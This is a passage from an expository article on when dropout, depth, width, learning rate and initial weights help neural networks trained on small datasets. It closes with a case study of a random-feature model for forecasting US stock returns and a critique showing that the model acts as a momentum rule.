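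The penalty is more selective in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class. Wager and colleagues show that a feature's penalty is approximately a sum over the training examples, and that an example adds to it only if the feature is nonzero and the model is unsure of the class. A feature that is usually zero can therefore keep a large weight with little penalty if the model is confident of the class whenever the feature is nonzero.

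They tested this with 75 training examples. All the signal was in 50 rare features, each active 4 per cent of the time, and another 1,000 features were always active but carried no signal. On test examples with some signal, tuned dropout was right 73 per cent of the time and a tuned ridge penalty 66 per cent. Over all test examples the figures were 55 and 53 per cent, so dropout helped, but both models were close to guessing. Dropout's advantage also depends on the data. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, construct some data sources that provably suit dropout better than a ridge penalty, and others that provably suit the ridge penalty better.

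### From 100 digits to 50,000

Srivastava and colleagues wrote that a good regulariser should let a model with many parameters predict well after training on a small dataset. To test whether dropout does this, they trained a network with about four million weights on random MNIST subsets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 digits. Throughout, they kept each hidden unit with probability q = 0.5 and each input with q = 0.8.

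"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" (Srivastava et al., 2014) reports that dropout gave no improvement when networks were trained on 100 or 500 MNIST digits. It did help on larger subsets, where the gain grew with the amount of data up to a point and then declined. The paper attributes the failure on the smallest subsets to the network having enough parameters to overfit "even with all the noise coming from dropout". It concludes that each combination of architecture and dropout rate has a "sweet spot", an amount of data too large for the network to memorise with dropout but small enough that it would overfit without it.

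The experiment tested one recipe at six sample sizes. It did not tune q, the width or the training time for 100 digits, so it does not show how well dropout can work at that size. In the linear example, the same q is too high for one sample and too low for another.

Zhao (2021) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Effect of Dropout*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The original paper omits details such as the learning rate and the number of epochs for this experiment, so Zhao had to choose them. Dropout again helped only in a middle range of dataset sizes. Zhao describes the original result as dropout raising the error on small datasets, but the original paper reports only that it did not help.

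Zhao then trained networks on 10 to 10,000 examples of artificial data with two classes, using 100 networks for each setting. In one task, nine of the ten inputs carried no information about the class. To measure how far a network relied on them, Zhao removed the informative input from the trained network and checked how many training examples it still classified correctly. Dropout reduced this reliance in large samples but increased it in small ones.

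The dropout rate may explain part of this. Zhao dropped inputs with probability 0.5, so the only informative input was missing from half of the training steps. In those steps, the network could fit the labels only by using the noise. Srivastava and colleagues usually kept inputs with probability 0.8, which would remove the informative input from a fifth of the steps.

Wider networks needed more data before dropout helped. About 100 examples were enough with 10 units in each of two hidden layers, but at least 1,000 examples were needed with 1,000 units per layer. This agrees with Srivastava and colleagues' explanation, since a wider network can memorise more examples despite the noise.

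Zhao prefers a different explanation. A small dataset is easy to fit, so the trained network is a simple function in which many units do the same job, and dropping some of them makes little difference. Consistent with this, networks trained without dropout on small samples had smaller weights than those trained on middle-sized samples, and lost less accuracy when Zhao switched off some of their units at test time. Weight decay, which drops no units, also helped only in a middle range of sample sizes. Zhao acknowledges that this evidence is correlational and comes from a few artificial tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since in both the network ends up fitting very small samples about as it would have without dropout.

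*Categorical Perception* (2020) similarly predicts, from a theory of how networks learn categories, that dropout should make performance worse if there are too few examples to learn the structure of the categories. The paper does not test this on small samples.

### Small datasets on which dropout helped

Three results show that dropout can help on small datasets. In Birchfield's task of telling plus signs from circles with 12 training images, mean validation accuracy over eight seeds was 62.8 per cent without dropout and 70.2 per cent with it. The difference is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence. Birchfield applied dropout only to one layer of 64 units, which is gentler than applying it to the inputs and every hidden layer, and widened the network first so that it would have units to spare.

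Srivastava and colleagues tested dropout on one small dataset, which had 2,932 training examples from genetics with 1,014 features each. The task was to predict how cells splice RNA. A network with dropout scored 567 (higher is better), compared with 440 for a network with early stopping and 487 for the best of the simpler methods. A Bayesian neural network, which averages over many settings of the weights according to how well each fits the data, scored 623. The dropout network had thousands of hidden units, and the Bayesian network had a few tens.

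The third result comes from survival prediction. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) trained three kinds of network on data from 295 patients, with 4,912 features each, trying drop rates of 0, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. Networks with dropout did better in most settings, but the best rate varied with the architecture and with the criterion used to choose the model. Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, did not search for the best rate in their experiment on dataset size.

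### Dropout and the double descent peak

Since the dropout penalty is a form of ridge penalty, it should also remove the peak at the interpolation threshold. With any keep-probability q below 1, a linear regression cannot fit noisy outputs exactly, however many features it has. The table uses the earlier regression with 40 features, noise variance 1 and signal strength 4. For independent features with variance 1, each feature's squared length is close to n, so dropout is approximately a ridge penalty of n(1 − q)/q. Setting this equal to the best penalty, 10 here, gives a best q of n/(n + 10).

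| Training examples | Excess risk, no dropout | Excess risk, q = 0.5 | Best q | Excess risk, best q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.05 | 2.62 | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| 38 | 38.2 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 1.64 |
| 60 | 2.11 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Even an untuned dropout rate of 0.5 removes the peak at 38 examples. At 200 examples, however, it does almost five times worse than no dropout. Its excess risk cannot fall below 1, because it always halves the coefficients and so loses a quarter of the signal.

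Yang and Suzuki (2023), in *Dropout Drops Double Descent*, found the same in simulations with 500 features, noise variance 0.25 and signal strength 1. With q = 0.8, which they picked from their plots as close to the best, test error fell steadily as the sample grew. This value worked because the best ridge penalty in their set-up is 125, and by the ridge formula a q of 0.8 produces exactly that penalty when n is 500, where the double descent peak occurs. With 100 examples, q would have to be 0.44 to produce the same penalty.

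They also ran two experiments on images. A model with a layer of fixed random ReLU units, trained on photographs of clothing, showed no peak as the sample grew. On CIFAR-10, they trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths, using a set-up from Nakkiran and colleagues, and added dropout before the final layer. With a suitable q, the peak disappeared, including when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

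Their theorem is much narrower than these results. It concerns an approximate formula for the test error that is valid only if q/(1 − q) is less than 1/(1 + √(p/n))². This means q must always be below 0.5, and below 0.2 when p = n, so the theorem doesn't cover the 0.8 they recommend. They conjecture, but do not prove, that more data never raises the expected test error under dropout.

### What the best rate depends on

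The best dropout rate for a neural network also depends on the noise in its training data. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, calculated how for a network with one hidden layer of K units that learns to imitate another network with M units, from outputs with added noise of variance σ². When K is larger than M, several units learn the same thing. If they always train on the same examples, they also learn the same noise, and their errors add up. Dropout sometimes trains them separately, so their errors differ and partly cancel when the network sums their outputs. This is a precise version of the argument about co-adaptation. But dropout also makes each unit train less often, so it learns the signal more slowly.

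Early in training, dropout helps only if

σ² > M [2/((4K − 1)η) − 1/3],

where η is the step size. For K = 2, M = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.24, compared with a variance of 1/3 in the noise-free output. Above it, the best q falls as the noise grows, to 0.78 at a noise variance of 0.5, 0.57 at 1 and 0.38 at 2. If one tunes the step size as well, the best q early in training is 1, which means no dropout. Some of the benefit of dropout may therefore come from making up for too large a step size.

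Later in training, heavy dropout can stop the units from specialising in different parts of the target. With moderate noise, the best q then depends on how long training lasts. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) extends the calculation to dropout rates that change during training.

Mori and Mignacco assume a new example at every training step, so their network never trains on the same noisy label twice and cannot memorise it. Someone with only 100 examples reuses each one hundreds of times. The theory therefore explains how dropout handles noise, but not why dropout failed when the training set was 100 digits.

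In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) let a network learn its drop rates along with its weights. On MNIST, the learned rates fell as the training set grew, reaching zero in the first two layers of a network with three hidden layers. In most layers, the rates rose with the number of hidden units. Both trends agree with the linear calculation, in which less data and more noise call for more dropout.

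The best drop rate also depends on the form of the true relation. If an effect depends on k inputs acting together, the network can learn it only from steps where all k are present, which happens with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.5 and three inputs, that is one step in eight. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) tested this on newsgroup posts altered to contain a strong effect of one, two or three inputs. The best drop rates were 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, respectively. On bicycle hire records, where demand depends on combinations of hour, day and week, the best rate was zero.

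### Ten datasets, one procedure

Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, compared nine regularisation methods on five numeric and five image datasets. For each dataset, they first tuned a network without regularisation, including its depth, width, learning rate and number of epochs. They then kept those settings and tuned each method separately. The table gives the average F1 score (higher is better) over 15 training runs, with and without dropout:

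| Dataset | Examples | No regularisation | Dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoes (images) | 824 | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Bean leaves (images) | 1,167 | 0.561 | 0.470 |
| Handwritten numerals (numeric) | 2,000 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Balls (images) | 3,745 | 0.224 | 0.099 |
| White wine (numeric) | 4,898 | 0.462 | 0.459 |
| Gamma telescope (numeric) | 19,020 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Liver cirrhosis (numeric) | 25,000 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
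| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.740 | 0.477 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 70,000 | 0.810 | 0.644 |
| Diabetes (numeric) | 70,692 | 0.733 | 0.739 |

Dropout gave a statistically significant improvement on only two datasets, and both gains were small. It made performance much worse on several of the image datasets. Opperman and colleagues conclude that dropout may be ineffective on smaller models and datasets. However, the largest drop in performance was on CIFAR-10, one of the largest datasets, and performance on the smallest dataset barely changed.

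A more likely cause is that the width, learning rate and training time were chosen without dropout and then kept when it was added. A width that is best without dropout leaves too few active units once dropout switches some of them off. Srivastava and colleagues advise dividing that width by q, raising the learning rate 10 to 100 times and training for longer. Some of the tuned drop rates were zero, so the search could turn dropout off in at least some layers, but the rates it selected cut the CIFAR-10 score by a third. When Srivastava and colleagues designed a convolutional network with dropout in mind, dropout lowered its error on CIFAR-10 from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent.

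Adding dropout to a network tuned without it is therefore a poor test of the method, though many people do this. A fair test requires tuning the width, learning rate, training time and q together. With 100 examples, that means comparing many more candidates on the same few validation points, so the best score depends more on luck.

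## Why the effect of architecture is hard to predict

The effect of dropout depends on the network's width, the learning rate and the training time. Even without dropout, the effects of these settings depend on one another, so it is hard to predict whether a different network will do better on a small dataset. Test error can rise or fall as a network grows, and adding width affects it differently from adding depth. A size that lowers test error with one learning rate or set of starting weights can raise it with another. Networks with the same validation error can also make very different predictions on new data.

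### Depth is not another kind of width

Once a network is wide enough to fit its training data, widening it further usually lowers test error. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, tested whether adding layers does the same. They trained ResNets of 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, at several widths. At each of the three larger widths, the networks reached almost zero training loss, but test loss fell and then rose as depth increased. With 5,000 images, test loss rose with depth. Larger filters also raised test loss.

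Earlier studies found that deeper image networks do better, but Nichani and colleagues point out that those networks had not fitted their training data exactly. Their own results are consistent with this. Their narrowest ResNets did not reach zero training loss even at great depth, and the test loss of these networks fell as depth increased, then levelled off without clearly rising.

The difficulty of training very deep networks doesn't explain the result. The researchers repeated the test with kernel regression that mimics an infinitely wide convolutional network. This method uses a formula to fit the training data exactly and has no random starting weights. When they trained it on 250 images of planes and 250 of trucks, the test loss again fell and then rose as they increased the depth.

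To explain the curve, they analyzed a simpler case, an infinitely wide convolutional network with linear units. Its prediction depends on a similarity score between images. The score is the sum of the products of each pixel in one image with each pixel in the other, with a weight for each pair of positions. If the final layer averages over the image, a network without convolutional layers gives every pair the same weight. Each added layer replaces the weight of a pair (i, j) with the sum of the weights of (i − 1, j − 1), (i, j) and (i + 1, j + 1), counting positions outside the image as zero. The weights of pairs that lie far apart grow more slowly because their sums include positions outside the image after fewer layers.

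For a row of only four pixels, we can do this by hand. The table gives the largest weight at each distance, as a share of the largest weight on a pixel paired with itself:

| Convolutional layers | One pixel apart | Two apart | Three apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With no layers, the model uses only the total brightness of the image. With 50 layers, it compares images almost pixel by pixel and ignores how neighbouring pixels relate. The best depth is in between, where the model combines pixels over about the right distance, which depends on the images. When Nichani and colleagues fitted this model to ten handwritten zeros and ones, test loss was lowest at about the depth where the weights lined up best with the true coefficients. Depth makes no difference in this linear model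 if the network treats opposite edges of the image as joined, a detail that a modeller would hardly expect to matter.

Depth behaves differently again on tables of numbers. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, trained networks on 500 simulated examples with five inputs and noise of variance 1. These are some of their average test errors over five runs:

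| Units per hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10.82 | 13.56 | 20.78 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.43 | 4.21 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 3.21 | 3.05 |
| 175 | 5.00 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| 500 | 3.56 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 3.17 | 3.83 |

With one hidden layer, the error shows double descent as width grows. Going from one layer to four increased the error at 16 units and greatly reduced it at 100. Even the best networks had an error of about 3, of which noise accounts for 1. Kim and colleagues cut the learning rate for the last network in the four-layer column from 0.002 to 0.0001 to keep its training stable, so its error is not directly comparable with the others.

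### More than one peak

Test error can also peak more than once. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) reports two peaks as the training set grew, one where the number of examples matched the number of input features and the other where it matched the number of trained weights. The first peak appeared only when the noise was stronger than the signal.

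Mei and Montanari split a unit's output into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder that acts as a ridge penalty, and both peaks follow from this split. However many units there are, their linear parts carry only as many independent features as the network has inputs, so they behave like a regression with one coefficient per input. The error of such a regression peaks when there are as many examples as inputs. The remainders lower this peak, but they stop helping when the number of examples reaches the number of trained weights, which is where the second peak appears.

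The relative height of the peaks depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. d'Ascoli and colleagues score the linearity of these functions from 0 to 1. Tanh scores about 0.92, so its built-in penalty is weak and the first peak is high. The first peak is much lower for ReLU, which scores 0.5. Replacing tanh with ReLU therefore changes how the same network responds to more data.

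Widening a network doesn't remove the first peak, because that peak's position depends only on the number of inputs. Averaging ten networks with different starting weights lowered the second peak but left the first almost unchanged. Weight decay had a similar effect, although the researchers tried only a few strengths, and a penalty tuned to such heavy noise might have lowered the first peak more. The first peak also forms early in training, so early stopping may not avoid it.

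Real inputs can complicate the pattern further. On CIFAR-10, the trained networks had no clear peak in test error where the number of examples matched the number of inputs, but their error was high over a wide range of smaller training sets. One likely reason is that image features vary on many scales. In a regression with 15 strong and 15 weak features, for example, error can peak at 15 examples and again at 30. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) calculates exact curves for groups of features on widely separated scales and shows that regression can have any number of descents, and that error can also peak several times during training.

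Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *Multiple Descent* that the expected error of minimum-norm regression can follow any sequence of rises and falls, such as down, up, down, down, up, as features are added, starting just past the interpolation threshold. They show how to build features that produce a given sequence.

The construction uses two kinds of feature:

- A faint Gaussian feature lowers the error, because it acts as a small extra ridge penalty.
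- A feature with values clustered around zero, μ and −μ can raise the error. Occasionally every training value lies near zero, so the data say little about the feature's coefficient. If the feature is then large in a new example, the prediction can be far off.

The expected error can rise by any amount if μ is large enough, but a very large rise depends on extremely rare samples. With 20 examples, all the training values fall in the cluster around zero about once in 3.5 billion samples. The theorems also assume that the outputs are pure noise or contain only a weak signal. Chen and colleagues say that such complicated curves are rare in practice. Their result shows that no general law determines the shape of the curve, which depends on the data, the training method and even the order in which features are added.

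### A rise in error that came from the learning rate

When researchers change a network's size, they often change its training too. Kim and colleagues repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiment on 4,000 MNIST images, training networks with one hidden layer of various widths. Test error fell a second time between 50 and 1,000 units, as expected, but rose again in much wider networks, a pattern they call "double ascent".

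However, they had used a learning rate of 0.01 for networks of up to 2,000 units and 0.001 for wider ones. They then retrained a network with 5,000 units in four ways. The training loss reached zero each time, but the test losses differed:

| Epochs | Test loss, learning rate 0.01 | Test loss, learning rate 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.048 | 0.523 |
| 40,000 | – | 0.515 |
| 100,000 | – | 0.497 |

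Raising the learning rate cut the test loss by a factor of 11 and removed the second rise. Training for 25 times as many epochs at the lower rate made little difference. The learning rate caused the rise that had seemed to come from width. All four networks looked equally good on training loss alone.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave networks of 4,000 to 8,000 units random hidden weights and trained only the output weights. These networks also fitted the training images perfectly, but their test errors were very large. They conclude that a network needs to learn good features to predict well. That may be true, but Belkin and colleagues had already obtained good predictions on MNIST from networks with random hidden units, provided there were many more units than images. Widths of 4,000 to 8,000 are close to the interpolation threshold for 4,000 images, where such networks do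 worst. The starting values of the output weights may also have contributed to the large test errors.

### How the starting weights and step size choose a fit

A network with more weights than examples can fit its training data in many ways, and training ends at one of them. In linear regression, that is the exact fit nearest to the starting coefficients, so training does not change the coefficients in directions that the training examples do not cover.

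With independent standard Gaussian features, n examples and p coefficients that start at random values with standard deviation s, this adds s²(p − n) to the excess risk. The table applies this to the earlier regression with 20 examples, noise variance 1 and signal strength 4:

| Features (p) | Start at zero | Start with s = 0.1 | Start with s = 1/√p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.55 |
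| 100 | 3.45 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.94 | 13.74 | 4.92 |

If the standard deviation of the initial output weights stays at 0.1 as the model grows, a model with 1,000 features does far worse than one with 40. If it shrinks instead, most of that difference disappears. The effect of size therefore depends on a setting that many users let their software choose. Kim and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1 at every width in their experiment with random hidden weights.

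The step size does not affect where gradient descent ends in linear regression, as long as it is small enough for training to converge. In a network it can. Take a network with a single linear hidden unit,

prediction = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

and train it on one example with inputs (1, 1) and output 2, using half the squared error as the loss. Start at a = 4, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. Every step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so their difference stays at 1. For a new input (1, −1), the prediction is a(w₁ − w₂), which equals a.

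With a step size of 0.01, the network settles smoothly at an exact fit with a = 4.0. With a step size of 0.1, it overshoots several times before settling at an exact fit with a = 0.83. Both networks predict 2 for the training input, but for the new input the first predicts 4.0 and the second predicts 0.83. If the true relation is y = x₁ + x₂, the right answer for the new input is 0.

Training with the larger step size cannot settle near the first solution because the loss is too sharply curved there. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηv, where η is the step size and v the curvature. If ηv is more than 2, the error grows at every step. At an exact fit, this network's greatest curvature is (w₁ + w₂)² + 2a². That is about 32 at a = 4, but a step size of 0.1 is stable only up to a curvature of 20, so training moves away until it reaches a flatter fit. At either solution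 the training error and the gradient are zero, so extra epochs change nothing.

This may be part of the reason why the higher learning rate helped on MNIST, but Kim and colleagues did not test for it. Their explanation is that gradient descent approaches its preferred solution very slowly when the learning rate is low. A higher learning rate is not always better, though. In their simulated regression with 500 examples, they multiplied the learning rate by factors from two thirds to one and a half. Test error stayed nearly the same in networks with fewer than 500 units, but it changed noticeably at the higher rates in wider networks.

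### Networks that validation data cannot tell apart

The two solutions of the small network above would also make identical predictions on validation data from the same source if x₁ and x₂ were always equal there. Their predictions differ only when x₁ and x₂ differ. D'Amour and co-authors called this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently on other data. They retrained networks with different random seeds and found that versions with nearly equal held-out scores could differ much more on data unlike the training data.

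A larger validation set reduces chance errors, but it does not resolve underspecification if it still lacks the situations in which the networks differ.

The seed can also matter when new data come from the same source as the training data. In the linear regression with 20 examples, 100 features and random starting coefficients of standard deviation 0.1, two runs with different seeds fit the data perfectly and have the same expected error. Their predictions for a new input typically differ by about 1.3, more than the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the predictions of ten such runs cuts the excess risk due to the starting coefficients from 0.80 to 0.08. Random-feature networks show a peak in test error even without label noise, and d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute it mainly to this kind of variation, which in those networks comes from the random hidden weights.

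The features a network uses can also change in ways that test error does not show. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, followed a ResNet18 through training on CIFAR-10 and estimated how many units in its last convolutional layer responded to shape and how many to texture. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, reliance on shape fell and rose with test error through the first descent and the following peak. With correct labels, test error had no double descent, but the balance between shape and texture still fell and rose. This pattern may not be general, since the link with test error almost disappeared on CIFAR-100 and reversed on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of the labels wrong.

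### When the choice matters less

Some evidence suggests that architecture matters little once a network is large enough and training stops early. Jensen and Koopman (2026), in *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, compared 55 architectures with one to three hidden layers on simulated time series of 250 to 5,000 observations. They trained on the first 60 per cent of each series and used the next 20 per cent for early stopping, with a patience of 50. Validation loss was similar across most architectures. Only very narrow networks ever did clearly worse, mainly when the true relation was a wavy curve and there was enough data or signal to learn it.

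This agrees with the finding of Caruana and colleagues that an oversized network usually does little harm with early stopping. But the test was favourable because the data had only two inputs and the signal-to-noise ratio was never above 1, so much of the loss came from noise that no architecture could remove. The comparison also used the validation data that determined when training stopped, so equal validation losses do not guarantee equal errors on new data.

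Kim and colleagues found something similar without early stopping on three small real datasets. The smallest had 270 training examples on the drag of yachts. With 100 units per layer, the test error fell from 0.49 with two hidden layers to 0.29 with five, then rose to 0.44 with seven. With 2,000 units per layer, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 at every depth. The test sets had only 38 examples and the spread between random splits was about 0.07, so most differences between the larger networks could be chance. For median home values in 400 census tracts around Boston, deeper networks usually did better, but width hardly mattered beyond five layers.

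More data can remove the effect of architecture. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues generated data from a network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of five units each. With 500 examples, a network of the same shape had a test error of 0.05, and one with two hidden layers of 1,000 units had 0.21. All the networks they tried had a training error of 0.01 or less. With 50,000 examples, all of these networks had a test error of 0.01.

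### Built-in preferences that fit the data

In that experiment, the best architecture for a small sample was the one that matched the source of the data. Nichani and colleagues prove a related result for minimum-norm regression. An architecture can favour some input directions by scaling them up, so that fitting the data along them takes smaller coefficients. They show that shifting this preference towards the direction of the true coefficients never increases bias. But the variance due to noise is lowest when the scaling makes all directions vary equally, so reducing bias can conflict with reducing variance.

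Favoring the right feature can greatly reduce excess risk. With 20 training examples, 100 features, noise variance 1 and signal strength 4, ordinary minimum-norm regression has an excess risk of 3.45. Multiplying one feature by 10 before fitting lowers this to about 0.3 if that feature carries all the signal, and raises it only to about 3.7 if it carries none. The increase is small because the model can still use the other 99 features.

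Convolution is a preference of this kind, based on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. Both assumptions are true of most photographs, so the preference transfers between image tasks. The depth experiments show that it also has to work at the right scale. Tables of blood tests or household finances have no such general structure, since the order of the columns is usually arbitrary, so a useful preference has to come from knowledge of the particular problem.

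## A test case: forecasting stock returns from twelve months of data

A model can also have a built-in bias that its users don't know about. Finance researchers have argued for several years over a possible example, a regression with 12,000 coefficients that seemed to forecast the American stock market after being fitted to only 12 months of data. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reported the result along with a theory of why extra parameters help. At least six papers have challenged it, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025).

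### A network with a random first layer

The task is to forecast next month's return on the whole US stock market minus the return on safe government debt. The 15 inputs, all known today, are last month's return and 14 standard predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and interest-rate spreads.

Kelly and colleagues expanded these 15 numbers into thousands of features with a method called random Fourier features. It draws 15 random weights ω from a standard Gaussian distribution, computes the weighted sum ω·x of the predictors x, and records two features, sin(2ω·x) and cos(2ω·x). Repeating this with 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features. The forecast is a weighted sum of these features.

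The model is a two-layer network like Mei and Montanari's, with a random, fixed first layer and sinusoidal activation functions. Training fits only the second layer, which makes it a linear regression, so the interpolation threshold is at 12 features, one for each month of data.

Kelly and colleagues fitted the model to the latest 12 months, forecast the next month, then moved the window forward a month and repeated this, using data from 1926 to 2020. They varied the number of features up to 12,000 and tried ridge penalties from near zero upwards. In the slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) says the short window is practical because it takes less computation to reach a thousand features per observation.

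Kelly and his coauthors judged the forecasts by a trading strategy that each month holds an amount of the market proportional to the forecast. Such strategies are usually scored by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation, stated per year. Volatility spiked near 12 features and then fell, while the average return kept rising as they added features. In Kelly's slides, the largest models have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, most of it unrelated to the market's movements. The original paper puts the improvement over holding the market at up to about 0.47, with a t-statistic near 3. The strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period.

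Most of these models had large squared errors, and their out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain, was well below zero. Kelly and colleagues argue that this need not matter to an investor. If every forecast is ten times too large, the squared error is enormous, but the investor also holds ten times as much. That multiplies both the average return and its standard deviation by ten, so the Sharpe ratio does not change.

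### The theory, and a ceiling on what it can explain

The theory treats the return as an unknown smooth function of the predictors plus noise. Models with more features approximate that function better, and past the interpolation threshold, adding features also lowers the variance of the minimum-norm forecasts. Kelly and colleagues prove that expected performance keeps rising with the number of features past this threshold, and they advise analysts to use the largest model they can compute. A suitable ridge penalty improves performance further.

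The theory assumes that, on average, every feature carries the same amount of signal, as when Belkin and colleagues added features in random order.

A model that improves with size may still learn very little. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) calculated how much such a model could learn from 12 months of data if its features were independent. With 12 examples and 12,000 coefficients, the minimum-norm fit recovers on average a thousandth of the squared length of the true coefficient vector. The strategy would have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.017 at the noise level in Kelly and colleagues' numerical example, and about 0.10 with no noise. The part of the strategy's actual performance that the market's movements could not explain had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3.

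The assumption of independent features is unrealistic, because all 12,000 are sinusoidal functions of the same 15 slowly changing numbers. Most of their variation could lie along a few directions, which the regression might learn. Checking this requires looking at how the regression uses the 12 returns.

### Twelve thousand coefficients become twelve weights

Let Z be the table of features, with 12 rows and 12,000 columns, r the list of the 12 returns that followed, and z today's features. The minimum-norm coefficients are b = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹r, so the forecast is

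z·b = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂, with w = (ZZᵀ)⁻¹Zz.

The model is thus a smoother, like those that Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar studied, meaning its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns.

The weights depend on the features only through products of one month's feature vector with another's. Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the product for months with predictors x and x′, divided by 6,000, is the average of cos(2ω·(x − x′)) over the 6,000 random draws. With that many draws, the average is typically within 0.01 of its expected value,

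k(x, x′) = exp(−2 × squared distance between x and x′).

The similarity is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical months and close to 0 for very different ones. Beyond a few thousand features, adding more only brings the model closer to this fixed rule.

A three-month window shows how the weights come out. Economic predictors change slowly, so months close together resemble each other. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 for months one apart, 0.4 for two apart and 0.3 for three apart. Number the past months backwards from today, so that w₁ is the weight on the most recent return. The weights then solve

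w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 0.5

0.5w₁ + w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0.4

0.4w₁ + 0.5w₂ + w₃ = 0.3.

The right-hand sides are the similarities between today and each past month. If the predictors become more volatile and all the squared distances double, every similarity is squared, to 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, and the weights shrink:

| Weight on | Calm predictors | Volatile predictors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest return | 0.39 | 0.22 |
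| The one before | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| The one before that | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.62 | 0.35 |

If the last three returns were 2, −1 and 3 per cent, most recent first, the forecast is 0.77 per cent in the calm case and 0.44 per cent in the volatile one.

A momentum strategy buys after gains and sells after losses. The model here follows such a strategy, with smaller bets when the predictors are volatile, but it did not learn this from the returns. The three equations contain no returns, so the weights would be the same even if every gain in the window had been followed by a loss.

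The same formula would be more sensible with decades of data, because it would find past periods when conditions resembled today's, perhaps thirty years ago, and average the returns that followed. In a 12-month window, the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones.

Kelly and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation within the window, so the products no longer equal the Gaussian kernel. Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, proves that this distortion remains however many features there are, and measures average deviations of more than 40 per cent with 12,000 features and 12 months. The weighted-sum formula still holds, and Nagel found that forecasts from a slightly adjusted kernel rule have a correlation of 0.93 with the original forecasts.

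### Does the model learn from the returns?

To test the explanation, Nagel built a rule that uses no regression. It gives the past 12 returns weights in the proportions 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, and divides the total by the average variance of the 15 predictors over the same months. He compared its performance with that of the 12,000-feature model, without a ridge penalty, on three sets of data:

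| Data | 12,000 random features | Simple momentum rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered so that gains tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Predictors with randomly flipped changes | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The scores are information ratios, which are like Sharpe ratios but include only the part of the return that the market's movements cannot explain.

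The simple rule did better on the actual data. When Nagel controlled for the simple rule's returns as well as the market's, about two thirds of the large model's unexplained return disappeared, and the rest was statistically insignificant.

The second row is the strongest evidence. Nagel added artificial noise to the returns so that a good month tended to precede a bad one. A method that learns from data should have started betting against recent gains, or at least stopped betting on them. The 12,000-feature model kept buying after gains and lost money, even though its predictors included last month's return.

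For the third row, he randomly flipped the sign of each monthly change in each predictor. Performance hardly fell, even though the flips destroy most of the predictors' information about future returns. The flips preserve the predictors' slow movement and their calm and volatile periods.

The recession result has the same explanation. The strategy bets less when the predictors are volatile, which tends to happen around recessions. It also performed better with 12-month windows than with longer ones. One would expect a model short of data to improve with longer windows, though a relation between predictors and returns that changes over time could also explain this result.

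Nagel leaves open the possibility that large models are useful in finance. In a related method that compares thousands of individual stocks, 360 months of training data gave much higher Sharpe ratios than 12 months did, which he takes as a sign of real learning.

### Twenty-five years of data

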